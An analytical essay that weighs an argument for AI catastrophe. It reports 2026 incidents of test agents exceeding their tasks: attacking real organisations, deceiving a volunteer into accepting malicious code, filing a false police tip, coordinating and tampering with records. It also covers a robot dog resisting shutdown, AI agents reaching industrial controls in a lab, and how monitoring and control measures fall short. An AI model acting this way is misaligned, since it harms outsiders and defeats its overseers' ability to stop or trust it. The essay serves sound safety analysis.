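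None of the serious attempts succeeded. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected a file was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But it says several attempts came close and were stopped because people were alert, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

As at OpenAI, agents contacted one another. One left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left behind. Later agents found and used those accounts and materials.

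AISI attributes all of this to the agents' persistence in pursuing their task. In a number of runs, a badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, a situation similar to that of the ExploitGym agents with impossible tasks. But impossible tasks cannot fully explain the behavior, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly and overstepped anyway.

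In August AISI could not tell when the agent had understood that its actions were real. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) partly answered this question. The researchers recreated the test in simulation and questioned the model about what it was doing. As in July, Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, though Mythos 5 stood out.

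To compare models more broadly, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gives a model a cybersecurity challenge and tests whether it will attack unrelated people or organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have become better at recognising a test.

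Researchers cannot ethically let a model attack real strangers, so all such experiments have to use simulations, and a model that dismisses its victims as simulated is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behaviour in a simulation as important evidence anyway. The July incident supports this recommendation, because the same reasoning accompanied an attack on real people.

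### Government websites and a false tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder behaviour than the earlier incidents but a wider range of settings, including the company's own use of Claude. It bears on a possible objection to those incidents, that they all began with an instruction to attack something. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and got around limits on their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

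In one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone in the area who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic has said little about the models' assigned tasks, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the systems they reached. It judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than in the earlier incidents. It notified the agencies, briefed the White House and restricted some kinds of internet access during testing.

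Getting around a limit to fetch a web page is clearly task overreach. The false tip is harder to classify because it is difficult to see what task it could have advanced. It may have been a malfunction with no goal behind it. These cases matter mainly because they happened during routine work, rather than because of their severity. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also doing a routine job. Because milder forms of overreach evidently occur outside hacking exercises, developers cannot contain it just by isolating those exercises.

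### What the counts measure

The published figures are a poor basis for comparing how dangerous the agents were, because AISI and Anthropic counted different things under different conditions. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8% of its runs, and in about 21% of those involving Mythos 5. It gave its agents internet access and counted every action outside the scope of one hard test, including messages to strangers. Anthropic's July review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. It counted only break-ins to real systems, and its runs were more varied.

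The counts also use different units. Most of AISI's 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they aren't 19 separate incidents. The attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident, though it involved about 700 agents.

Trends over time are even harder to read. Announcements surged in July and August 2026, partly because people were searching records that nobody had searched before. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that OpenAI disclosed that two more models had escaped their tests on the same day that AISI published its findings. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had gone public, and one that it found was already six months old.

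The behaviour itself may also have become more common or more serious, because more capable agents can do more when they overstep and developers now let some of them run for days. Anthropic's four incidents took between 10 and 34 hours of active work per run. To separate a change in behaviour from a change in searching, researchers would need to give successive models the same tasks under the same conditions. The replications by Anthropic and AISI come closest to this. The newest models did better in them than Mythos 5, which is some evidence against the behaviour getting steadily worse.

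### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, thinks the world is already more than halfway to an AI takeover, on a route that begins inside an AI company. The technology site Techdirt and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, both reject the word "rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. She sees the behaviour as a form of reward hacking, a problem much older than agents, and fears that talk of rogue machines hides the human decisions behind each incident. She thinks people who deliberately equip agents to do harm are the more immediate danger.

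Mitchell is right about the human decisions. OpenAI restarted its tests after agents had taken over an internal system, Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about internet access, and AISI says it was too slow to reconsider an old judgement about risk. AISI also stresses that its conditions were unusually permissive and that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

But "you ask it to hack" does not cover what the agents did. OpenAI's instructions allowed each agent to exploit one flaw in one program, and nobody asked for an attack on another company. AISI set a puzzle about a simulated network, and an agent invented people to deceive a volunteer. Permission to test one system does not extend to others, even if the instructions don't mention them.

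Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, puts more weight on the fact that models from several developers do this. He told Stokel-Walker that the companies have billions of dollars' worth of reasons to prevent it and "still can't do it". If so, the problem goes beyond one company's mistake in training. He also thinks the science is too immature to show whether such behaviour is inevitable.

No investigator has found an agent in these incidents that carried a harmful aim of its own from one task to the next. But Mythos 5, at least, does seem repeatedly ready to harm outsiders when a task is hard and harm would help. This trait falls between overreach and a lasting misaligned goal, since it has no target until someone assigns a task. An agent with this trait partly lacks the concern for others that keeps Thorstad from robbing a bank, so it could do serious damage while pursuing an innocent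 goal. The damage would grow with the difficulty of the task and the reach of the agent's tools.

Cotra's estimate depends on how one measures the remaining distance. The Hugging Face attack had several elements of a takeover attempt, including large-scale cooperation, tampering with records, agents that sacrificed their own prospects, and access to the systems of the company that ran them. But the agents were trying to get a mark on a test that an agent could have passed by handing in the flag. The attack's coordinators disappeared when their runs ended, and after Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some of the remaining ones assumed something was broken and waited for someone to fix it. Agents trying to keep control would have needed to prepare for both events. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether these agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances.

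## How agents could affect physical devices, and what stands in the way

The agents in the 2026 incidents got into databases, accounts and code. None of the published reports describes damage to a machine. Killing a million people would normally require physical effects, so premise 3 has to hold for devices as well as for programs.

### How software moves a machine

An industrial control system consists of sensors, which turn physical quantities into readings; controllers, which are small single-purpose computers that send signals based on those readings; actuators, which turn the signals into physical changes; and screens from which staff supervise the equipment. In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level, and a controller compares the reading with the level the operators have chosen. If the water is too low, the controller signals a pump, which is the actuator,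 to start.

A safety interlock blocks a dangerous action regardless of the controller's commands. In a water tank, a float might rise with the water and cut the pump's power just before the tank overflows. An interlock also keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. Engineers can build an interlock from switches and wires, or write it as a program on a separate computer. An agent could in principle alter the program, but it couldn't rewire a switch by sending commands.

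Equipment of this kind is generally called operational technology. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, wrote the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Their definition covers building management systems, fire controls and door locks as well as factories and dams, so it includes the office heating in the earlier example.

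Software can damage physical equipment. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. But people wrote it for that purpose, without using an AI agent.

An agent could have physical effects by running a device that people had put it in charge of, gaining access to one that nobody had given it, or getting people to act.

### Machines that people hand over

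Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, survey the risks of AI systems that act through a body, such as robots, drones and self-driving cars. These machines already deliver packages, patrol public spaces and help in homes for the elderly. Perlo and colleagues divide the physical risks into deliberate and accidental harm.

The deliberate harm that Perlo and colleagues describe is mostly misuse. Researchers have shown that people can bypass robots' safety rules, much as they can with chatbots, and an attacker could then order a robot to run into someone. Accidents can also happen when a robot fails to account for its surroundings, as when a humanoid robot puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Models trained in simulation also tend to behave differently in the real world, a problem known as the reality gap. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports that industrial injuries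 rose after companies introduced AI-controlled robots. They list misaligned behaviour as one possible cause of accidents, but an ordinary malfunction could explain an accident like the spilled milk.

One test relates more directly to the argument about misaligned goals. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a robot dog that had to patrol a room. The model received images from the dog's camera and sent movement commands. A red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would switch the robot off at its next action. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown, for instance by changing the code that handled it. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation.

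With only ten trials, a result of three in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 60%, so the physical robot may have resisted as often as the simulated one. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common, but the model still sometimes resisted in simulation. It resisted by changing software and didn't need the robot's body to do so. The test therefore shows that behaviour already known from software tests can keep a physical machine running after someone has tried to stop it.

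The robot dog may have resisted shutdown for the same reason as the model in Palisade's earlier software test. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* traces that model's resistance to a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal, and the robot dog had also been assigned a task, to patrol. A robot dog that keeps patrolling after someone presses the shutdown button is a nuisance, but a heavier machine that kept working could injure that person.

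In industry, language models are still mostly used at some distance from the actuators. CISA and its partners describe plants as a stack of levels, with sensors and actuators at the bottom and business offices at the top. Near the machines, AI typically means narrower predictive models, which can for example detect early signs of a fault. Language models are typically used in the offices, where they may process data copied out of the plant.

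The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, because they are unreliable and can invent plausible falsehoods. AI may also respond too slowly for some control tasks. The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They also want processes to return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI's output crosses a set threshold.

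There is good public evidence that AI can run machines, and some that a language model will occasionally keep a machine running against a person's wishes. No case described here involves an agent using a machine it controlled to pursue a harmful aim of its own.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo's driverless taxis provide more than half a million rides a week. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that on 5 November 2026 three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo taxi tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Neither incident showed any sign of a hostile goal.

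On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then also stopped offering driverless freeway trips in other states, but went on testing there with a specialist in the driver's seat. The company says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. To return to California's freeways, it has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. That condition suggests the regulators thought the cars had malfunctioned by misreading the road.

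This was the second suspension of the year. Waymo had paused its freeway service after similar incidents in May, made corrections, and gradually resumed service from late July. According to the regulators, the cars still entered construction zones. Waymo's first attempt to fix a known fault had failed, even though the company had strong reasons to fix it and full access to its own software.

Waymo's overall safety record is nevertheless good. By the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had these results against comparable human drivers:

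| Type of crash | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|
| Crashes causing any injury | 82% fewer |
| Crashes causing serious injury or worse | 95% fewer |
| Crashes injuring pedestrians | 93% fewer |

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so miles driven by earlier versions are limited evidence about the current one. He also objects to the word "autonomous", because remote staff step in when a car has trouble.

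The record and the ban are compatible, because a fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average even if all its cars share a weakness. If one human driver misreads a road closure, the next may not, but cars that run the same software are likely to repeat the mistake.

The case is also evidence that people can stop a misbehaving fleet. The state withdrew its permission, and the company took the cars off the freeways. The cars' software did nothing to prevent this. An agent that resisted being switched off would be harder to stop.

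### Machines that nobody gave the agent

An agent might also break into a machine's controls. In October 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen published the results of a test of AI models in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting with access to the edge of the network, they reached the part that controls machinery in just over 16 minutes, and they adapted when something blocked them. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that the models moved a robot arm.

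Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services and benefits when such results alarm people. It also chose the goals and the laboratory. Even so, the result is important because the models did not know the equipment beforehand. Alspach (2026) reports in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* that industrial systems are highly specialised, and that the expertise and effort they demand have often discouraged hackers. Security experts told him that AI is dramatically lowering this barrier, but also giving defenders abilities they have never had before.

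Governments already treat attacks of this kind as a practical problem. In *Cyber chief*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that the country would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. CISA has warned that attackers use AI-generated programs against industrial controllers, according to *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026). But these warnings are about misuse, in which people choose the target. People also set the goals that the models pursued in the Booz Allen test.

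It remains conjecture that an agent could reach industrial machinery on its own initiative and do damage there. The 2026 incidents make this easier to imagine, because the agents involved left their practice targets and entered real organisations' systems. If one of those organisations had been a water company with poorly separated networks, an agent searching for a flag might have come across the pump controls. It would have had little reason to touch them, but it could have done harm unintentionally if it misunderstood what it had found.

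Moving a robot arm in a laboratory is also much easier than causing a disaster at a working plant. The attacker would have to know which change was dangerous, defeat or avoid the interlocks, and finish before the staff noticed. A test that measured only how quickly a model could reach the controls would leave out most of that difficulty.

Academic research offers limited help in judging how much difficulty remains. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies of threats to agent systems. Most of the evidence concerns attacks that corrupt an agent's instructions, memory or tools, and the paper lists the risks to physical systems among the open questions. Better tests need real equipment, and Anthropic has worked with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with physical systems on which researchers can test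 Claude under more realistic conditions.

### People who act on an agent's output

An agent without access to a valve can still affect it if a worker follows the agent's advice to turn it. That advice can cause harm even when the agent isn't being deceitful. CISA and its partners warn that false information from an AI system could mislead operators, resulting in unsafe conditions, damaged equipment or halted production. False alarms can distract operators, and people who rely heavily on the system may miss a danger that it fails to detect.

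The guidance includes a fictional example of an AI system that predicts failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The listed risk is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure seems worse, because the maintenance crew might put off an inspection that would have caught the fault. In that case the AI would affect the machine only through the crew's schedule.

The agencies recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This is a good defence in a plant where someone can walk over and listen to the generator. It is weaker for a person who supervises many remote sites through one screen, especially if the same software produces both the display and the advice.

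There is little evidence that an agent would deliberately mislead people to affect a machine. The agent that pressed a volunteer to accept malicious code in the UK institute's tests was trying to change only software, and it failed. Anthropic's test with the fictional trapped executive suggests that an agent with control over alarms could also do harm by keeping people from acting. It is unknown whether an agent could fool trained plant operators, who can consult gauges and colleagues.

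### Weapons

A weapon harms people when it works properly, so engineers can't simply add an interlock that prevents the harm. Protection depends on rules about who may order the weapon's use, and on equipment that enforces those rules. Perlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI-controlled drones for lethal use already existed, but that fully autonomous military robots were not yet common in combat.

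Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and the United States and Russia have both resisted a binding treaty.

In August 2023, while the talks were still under way, the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme that aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines, including drones, within 18 to 24 months.

The talks and the programme matter to premise 3, although neither involves an agent seizing a weapon, because a military can give software authority over weapons by policy. An agent would then not have to break in. Requiring a person to approve each strike guards against a faulty or misaligned system, but commanders may come under pressure to drop that requirement if an opponent's weapons react faster than a person can.

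### Gaps in the rules

Perlo and colleagues compared the laws on civilian machines in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom and found that the main gaps were in certification, testing and monitoring.

Self-driving cars are comparatively easy to certify because they usually stay on roads. A general-purpose robot might enter homes, shops and schools, and there is no process yet for certifying that it is safe in all of them. The EU's Machinery Regulation forbids a machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". That rule is sensible for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, but it is much less clear how to apply it to a household robot whose owner can ask for almost anything. Perlo and colleagues doubt that laboratories that now test locks and materials could assess such a robot, and it isn't obvious which regulator should do so.

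Many standard tests exist for AI that works only in software, but few exist for AI with a body, and no law requires manufacturers to use those few. Perlo and colleagues want tests of how well a robot's training in simulation carries over to the real world, and of whether the robot resists attempts to use it for harm.

Monitoring after sale is the least settled of the three. The Machinery Regulation requires data about safety decisions to be kept for a year, while the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. The regulation also requires that people be able to correct a machine at all times, but it doesn't make clear whether this means steering the machine as it acts or updating its software later, or who is responsible for it.

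California could act against Waymo because the company's cars needed a permit that the state could restrict. Perlo and colleagues want governments to require safety tests and certification before robots go into public use, which would give regulators similar power over other machines. Their paper mostly leaves out military and police uses.

### Whether the physical barriers would hold

Sceptics can point to several barriers between a misbehaving program and a disaster. Interlocks block the most dangerous actions, many plants keep their machinery on separate networks, and staff can take manual control. Machines also need people to maintain them.

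Interlocks seem to me the strongest of these, particularly wired ones, because they work even if an agent controls every computer on the site. But engineers build them against dangers they have foreseen. An interlock can stop a tank from overflowing, but it won't stop someone from leaving the tank half empty during a fire. The limits in the building simulation described earlier would have allowed 12°C in a full office for the same reason. And no simple switch could have detected that the lane ahead of a Waymo was closed.

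Separating networks helps most when information can travel only outward. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant for an AI system to analyse, without giving that system lasting access back in. The 16 minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory suggest that a weaker separation may not delay a capable agent for long. Some industrial devices now come with AI features that may need the internet to work, which gives owners a reason to connect them.

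Manual operation is not always a dependable fallback. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, from the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, cites a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, as The IT Nerd reports. A plant that falls short of that standard might still deliver a reduced service. But staff who seldom run equipment by hand lose the skill, which is one of the agencies' concerns about AI.

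The need for maintenance is a serious objection to scenarios in which AI permanently replaces people. Power stations and the data centres that agents run on need fuel and repairs. Until robots can do that work, an agent that disabled the human workforce would soon lose its electricity, so an agent that plans ahead would have reason to avoid this. The objection is weaker against a catastrophe that kills a million people. Most workers would survive, and an agent could cause such a catastrophe by mistake or while pursuing a goal that did not require the agent to survive.

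The main reply to the sceptics is that machines increasingly share software, so they can fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 1,000 machines has a one-in-1,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, about one machine fails per day, and the chance of all of them failing on the same day is effectively zero. If every failure comes from a fault shared by the whole fleet, the average is still one per day, but all 1,000 machines fail together about once every three years.

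Over any 100 days, the second fleet has about a 90% chance of no failures, so it would look much safer than the first until it failed. Waymo's excellent average therefore can't show how bad its worst day might be. Real fleets lie between these extremes, since a shared fault usually appears only under certain conditions, such as a closed freeway. Shared software also has an advantage, because a company can correct or halt every machine at once if it keeps control of the updates.

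Industrial plants vary more than the taxis in a fleet. A change that would be dangerous at one waterworks may do nothing at another with different pumps. An attack on many plants would therefore take separate work at each, which has protected them considerably. Booz Allen's result suggests that agents could do some of that work quickly, but it doesn't show that they could do it unnoticed at hundreds of defended sites.

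The protection these barriers offer also depends on how much control people choose to give agents. In May 2026, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies observed that organisations increasingly use agents in mission-critical environments. Their guidance recommends introducing agents gradually, with close monitoring and human oversight, according to Executive Gov. Owners who follow that advice will give up some of the savings that made agents attractive, but those who don't may connect their machinery, cut the staff who could run it by hand and give an agent permission to operate it before any agent has tried to take control.

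## Whether restricted access and human intervention would stop an agent

An obvious objection to Premise 4, that people will not stop harmful agents in time, is that people control the computers, electricity and accounts an agent needs. They can deny the agent access to anything dangerous, and cut its power if it misbehaves anyway.

In 2026, AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, and Hugging Face locked out the agents still in its systems. No published account of those incidents describes an agent preventing anyone from ending its run. But shutting down an agent works only if someone notices the problem, knows what to switch off and has the authority to do it before the harm is done. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. To guard against mistakes that fast, people need to limit an agent's access before it starts work.

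### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, an old rule in computer security, gives a person or program only the access that its task requires. A payroll clerk, for example, can open the salary records but not the customers' accounts. The rule limits damage whatever the cause, so a company can apply it without deciding whether an agent has goals. If PocketOS's agent had had access only to the test system, the same bad decision could have destroyed only test data.

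Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, build a wider framework around this principle. They focus on the decisions people make when deploying an AI system, because researchers do not agree on which abilities would let a system escape human control, how those abilities would combine or at what level they would become dangerous. That disagreement leaves little basis for a rule that depends on measuring those abilities.

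An AI system's deployment context is where people choose to use it and for what purpose. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction would probably do severe damage, and if complexity or a lack of time would help the damage spread. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. A system that helps an army select targets is in a high-stakes context, but one that transcribes the army's old documents is not, although both work in a military environment. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

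People also decide which resources and opportunities the system has. Stix and colleagues call these "affordances", and for an agent they are roughly the tools it can use. For each one, the owner should ask whether the task needs it and what else the agent could do with it. Granting extra permissions saves people work but reduces oversight, since an agent allowed to run any program can do so without its user knowing.

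### A maintenance agent at a water utility

Suppose a water utility wants an agent to schedule maintenance. The utility could start with its vans or with the pumps at its treatment works. The software and the job would be much the same, but missing a van's service could strand the van, while missing a pump's service could leave a town short of water.

If the utility chooses the pumps, the worst outcome depends on the agent's access and permissions:

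| What the agent can reach | What it may do | Worst plausible outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the maintenance records | Suggest a schedule for a planner to approve | A worn pump fails because the planner accepted bad advice |
| The live schedule | Change it without approval | Crews take too many pumps out of service in one week, and water pressure drops |
| The live schedule and the purchasing system | Change the schedule and order parts up to a spending limit | The same, plus wasted money up to the limit |
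| The live schedule and the pump controls | Change the schedule, but only read the controls | The same as with the schedule alone, if the read-only rule holds |
| The live schedule and the pump controls | Change the schedule and switch pumps off for maintenance | A district loses its water before staff can step in |

Whether the read-only rule holds depends on how the utility enforces it. If the rule appears only in the agent's instructions, the agent can still send a command to a pump. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had instructions. If the agent's account lacks permission to send commands, the pumps won't respond to it, whether the agent is confused or misaligned. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026 for organisations that test agents' cyber skills, cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.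 It recommends limited permissions, and login credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke.

The utility probably doesn't need to give the agent the pump controls. To schedule maintenance, the agent needs each pump's running hours and fault history, and the plant can send out a copy of that information. Removing the agent's access to the controls eliminates the worst outcome in the table with almost no loss to the utility.

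It is harder to decide whether an agent should be able to change a schedule or only suggest one. Approving each suggestion takes a planner's time, and a planner who has accepted 500 good schedules may barely read the next one. Stix and colleagues accept that the limits they propose make a system less useful. They also think much more capable systems might persuade badly informed users to grant them more access, or get around the limits in ways nobody can foresee.

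None of these outcomes at a single utility would kill close to a million people. But hundreds of utilities might buy the same agent and share its faults, just as Waymo's cars share faults. Stix and colleagues recommend checking for failures that spread between connected systems. A single utility could not do much of that checking alone, but a regulator or the agent's supplier would see more of the systems involved.

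### What limited the harm in the UK institute's tests

The most important safeguards in AISI's tests were two people who had no part in them. A maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public handled a suspicious file carefully. AISI credits their responses to ordinary good practice and caution about code written by AI.

The maintainer was in a good position to stop the agent because open-source projects hold proposed changes for approval. That gave the maintainer a specific piece of code to review, time to review it and the authority to reject it. A command to a pump takes effect without approval unless an engineer has designed the system to require it. Human review is therefore a poor safeguard for an agent whose owner bought it to act quickly, though it works well for actions that can be delayed.

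AISI's safeguards had gaps. It had allowed the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and did not expect them to use it against real people. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed it for about three days. Staff then needed an hour to stop the agents.

The sandbox that separated the agents from AISI's other systems held, but no agent tried to break out, so the incident provides little evidence of how strong the sandbox was.

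### Safeguards announced since

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that AISI had tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that it could now resume most of the paused tests. Later that month, AISI (2026) said the broader aim of this work was to create test environments that prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

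In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards for research, internal use and release to customers. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can also halt a research job, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It announced the suspension in October, when it also reported its models' unintended actions on government websites.

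Cutting off an agent's internet access is a stronger safeguard than human intervention because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. But a company can do this only during training and testing, because customers want agents that can use websites and accounts.

The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to halt. Finding the problem and deciding what to do may take much longer. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) modelled a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally, based on what real companies have published. One weak point they found was a 30-minute delay in monitoring. An agent that runs a command every five seconds would run 360 commands in 30 minutes, and seven in 35 seconds. Speeding up detection would therefore help much more than speeding up the halt further.

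Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes a similar criticism of the whole response to the summer's incidents. Verma argues that companies quickly locked down their systems, but the ability to detect a loss of control, which people need in order to contain one, has not kept pace with what the models can do.

Someone also needs the authority to give the order. Carlucci and colleagues found that published safety frameworks name a person who may expand the use of a model but nobody who may reduce it, and that they don't make clear who can order a pause. The finding covers only public documents, and the companies may well have settled the matter internally. OpenAI evidently had someone with that authority, because it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in the autumn. But an outsider can't check who would make the decision next time,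 or whether that person is also responsible for the product's launch date.

Carlucci and colleagues describe how ordinary variation in daily work can also erode safeguards gradually, without anyone deciding to weaken them. For example, a reviewer under pressure might approve a change after a quick look, and if nothing bad happens, quick looks become normal. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures, which would at least show whether they still work.

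### Whether access will keep widening

Stix and colleagues expect their framework to become harder to apply as AI systems improve. Companies will gain more by giving the systems wider access and using them in more sensitive settings, and companies and states that hold back will fall behind their competitors. Eventually, they argue, society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable AI system has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers one. They use "loss of control" only for events that do great damage and are at least difficult to contain. The trigger could be misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a fault that involves no conflicting goal. They call every deployment in such a state "a roll of the dice" because nobody can guarantee that neither will occur.

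There is good evidence of the pressure. Organisations already use agents in critical settings, and AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) acknowledges that capabilities have advanced faster than several risk management practices. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI proposes shared rules that would require every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. It has not said exactly where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

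But companies and regulators sometimes resist commercial pressure. OpenAI went ahead with its autumn pause even though it says the pause hurt its competitive position. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had already said that safeguards would guide how fast the company developed models. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways despite their good average record. Regulators still require two pilots on large passenger jets, although airlines would save money by using one.

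Most of the examples of restricted AI access followed an incident, which suggests that access widens until something goes wrong and then narrows for a while. That pattern is tolerable if the early incidents are small, but the restrictions would come too late if the first serious failure were a catastrophe. The 2026 restrictions also mostly cover AI developers' own laboratories, and a water utility or a bank may learn nothing from an incident there.

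Refusing to widen access would not be enough by itself, because Stix and colleagues' definition of a state of vulnerability also covers a system that could gain access on its own. The break-ins of 2026 make that part of the definition less speculative than it was when they wrote it. But getting into a poorly protected database is still far from getting everything needed for a loss of control on the scale they have in mind.

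### Whether a trigger must eventually occur

Stix and colleagues are right that nobody can rule out every malfunction in advance. Their example involves GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. When users asked what one rare string of characters meant, the model explained the word "distribute" instead. Nobody had predicted this, and solving the alignment problem would not have prevented it.

The example also shows that most malfunctions are harmless. A malfunction can trigger a loss of control only if it happens in a system with dangerous access, causes severe harm and is hard to stop. A malfunctioning system usually won't resist correction, so a malfunction without misalignment would have to do its damage quickly or spread through connected systems. Misalignment is a more plausible trigger for a long struggle, but it is also the one that safety research might make rarer.

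The word "eventually" matters a great deal here. If the chance of a triggering event is p each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in n years is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the yearly chance p stays at 1%, the chance of a trigger is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a century, and it approaches certainty if the state of vulnerability never ends. If p instead starts at 1% and halves every year as safeguards improve, the chance that a trigger ever occurs is about 2%. These figures are illustrations, and Stix and colleagues give no probabilities. They are right that safety is not guaranteed while the risk is above zero, but it does not follow that disaster is likely, let alone soon. For that, they would need to show that the yearly risk will stay above some minimum.

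Each new model, tool or use changes the risk, so a safety record from last year's system may not apply to this year's. A company that replaces its agents every few months may never keep one long enough to benefit from the decline in risk over time.

Stix and colleagues' list of triggers may also be too short, because they consider a loss of control implausible without a malfunction. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) disagree in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They apply a safety engineering method that treats people, software and machines as one control system, and they point out that such a system can become dangerous even when every component does exactly what its designers intended. At the water utility, one agent might postpone maintenance to save money while another runs the pumps harder to meet demand. Both would be doing their jobs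 well, but together they could wear out the pumps.

Stix and colleagues do not think disaster is inevitable. They recommend staying out of a state of vulnerability if possible. Failing that, they recommend preventing loss of control indefinitely with several layers of defence, including tests before deployment, limits on what a system can affect, monitoring and emergency plans. Their argument therefore supports premise 4 less strongly than its gloomiest sentences suggest. If triggers are rare and the defences usually work, a state of vulnerability could last a very long time without a catastrophe.

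### Responding after control has slipped

Emergency plans are the least developed of these layers. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) argues that planners need one kind of response for adversarial loss of control, where an AI system deliberately undermines human control, and another for accidental loss of control, where people lose control because of how systems interact. An accidental loss could occur, for example, when many agents compete for electricity faster than anyone can intervene.

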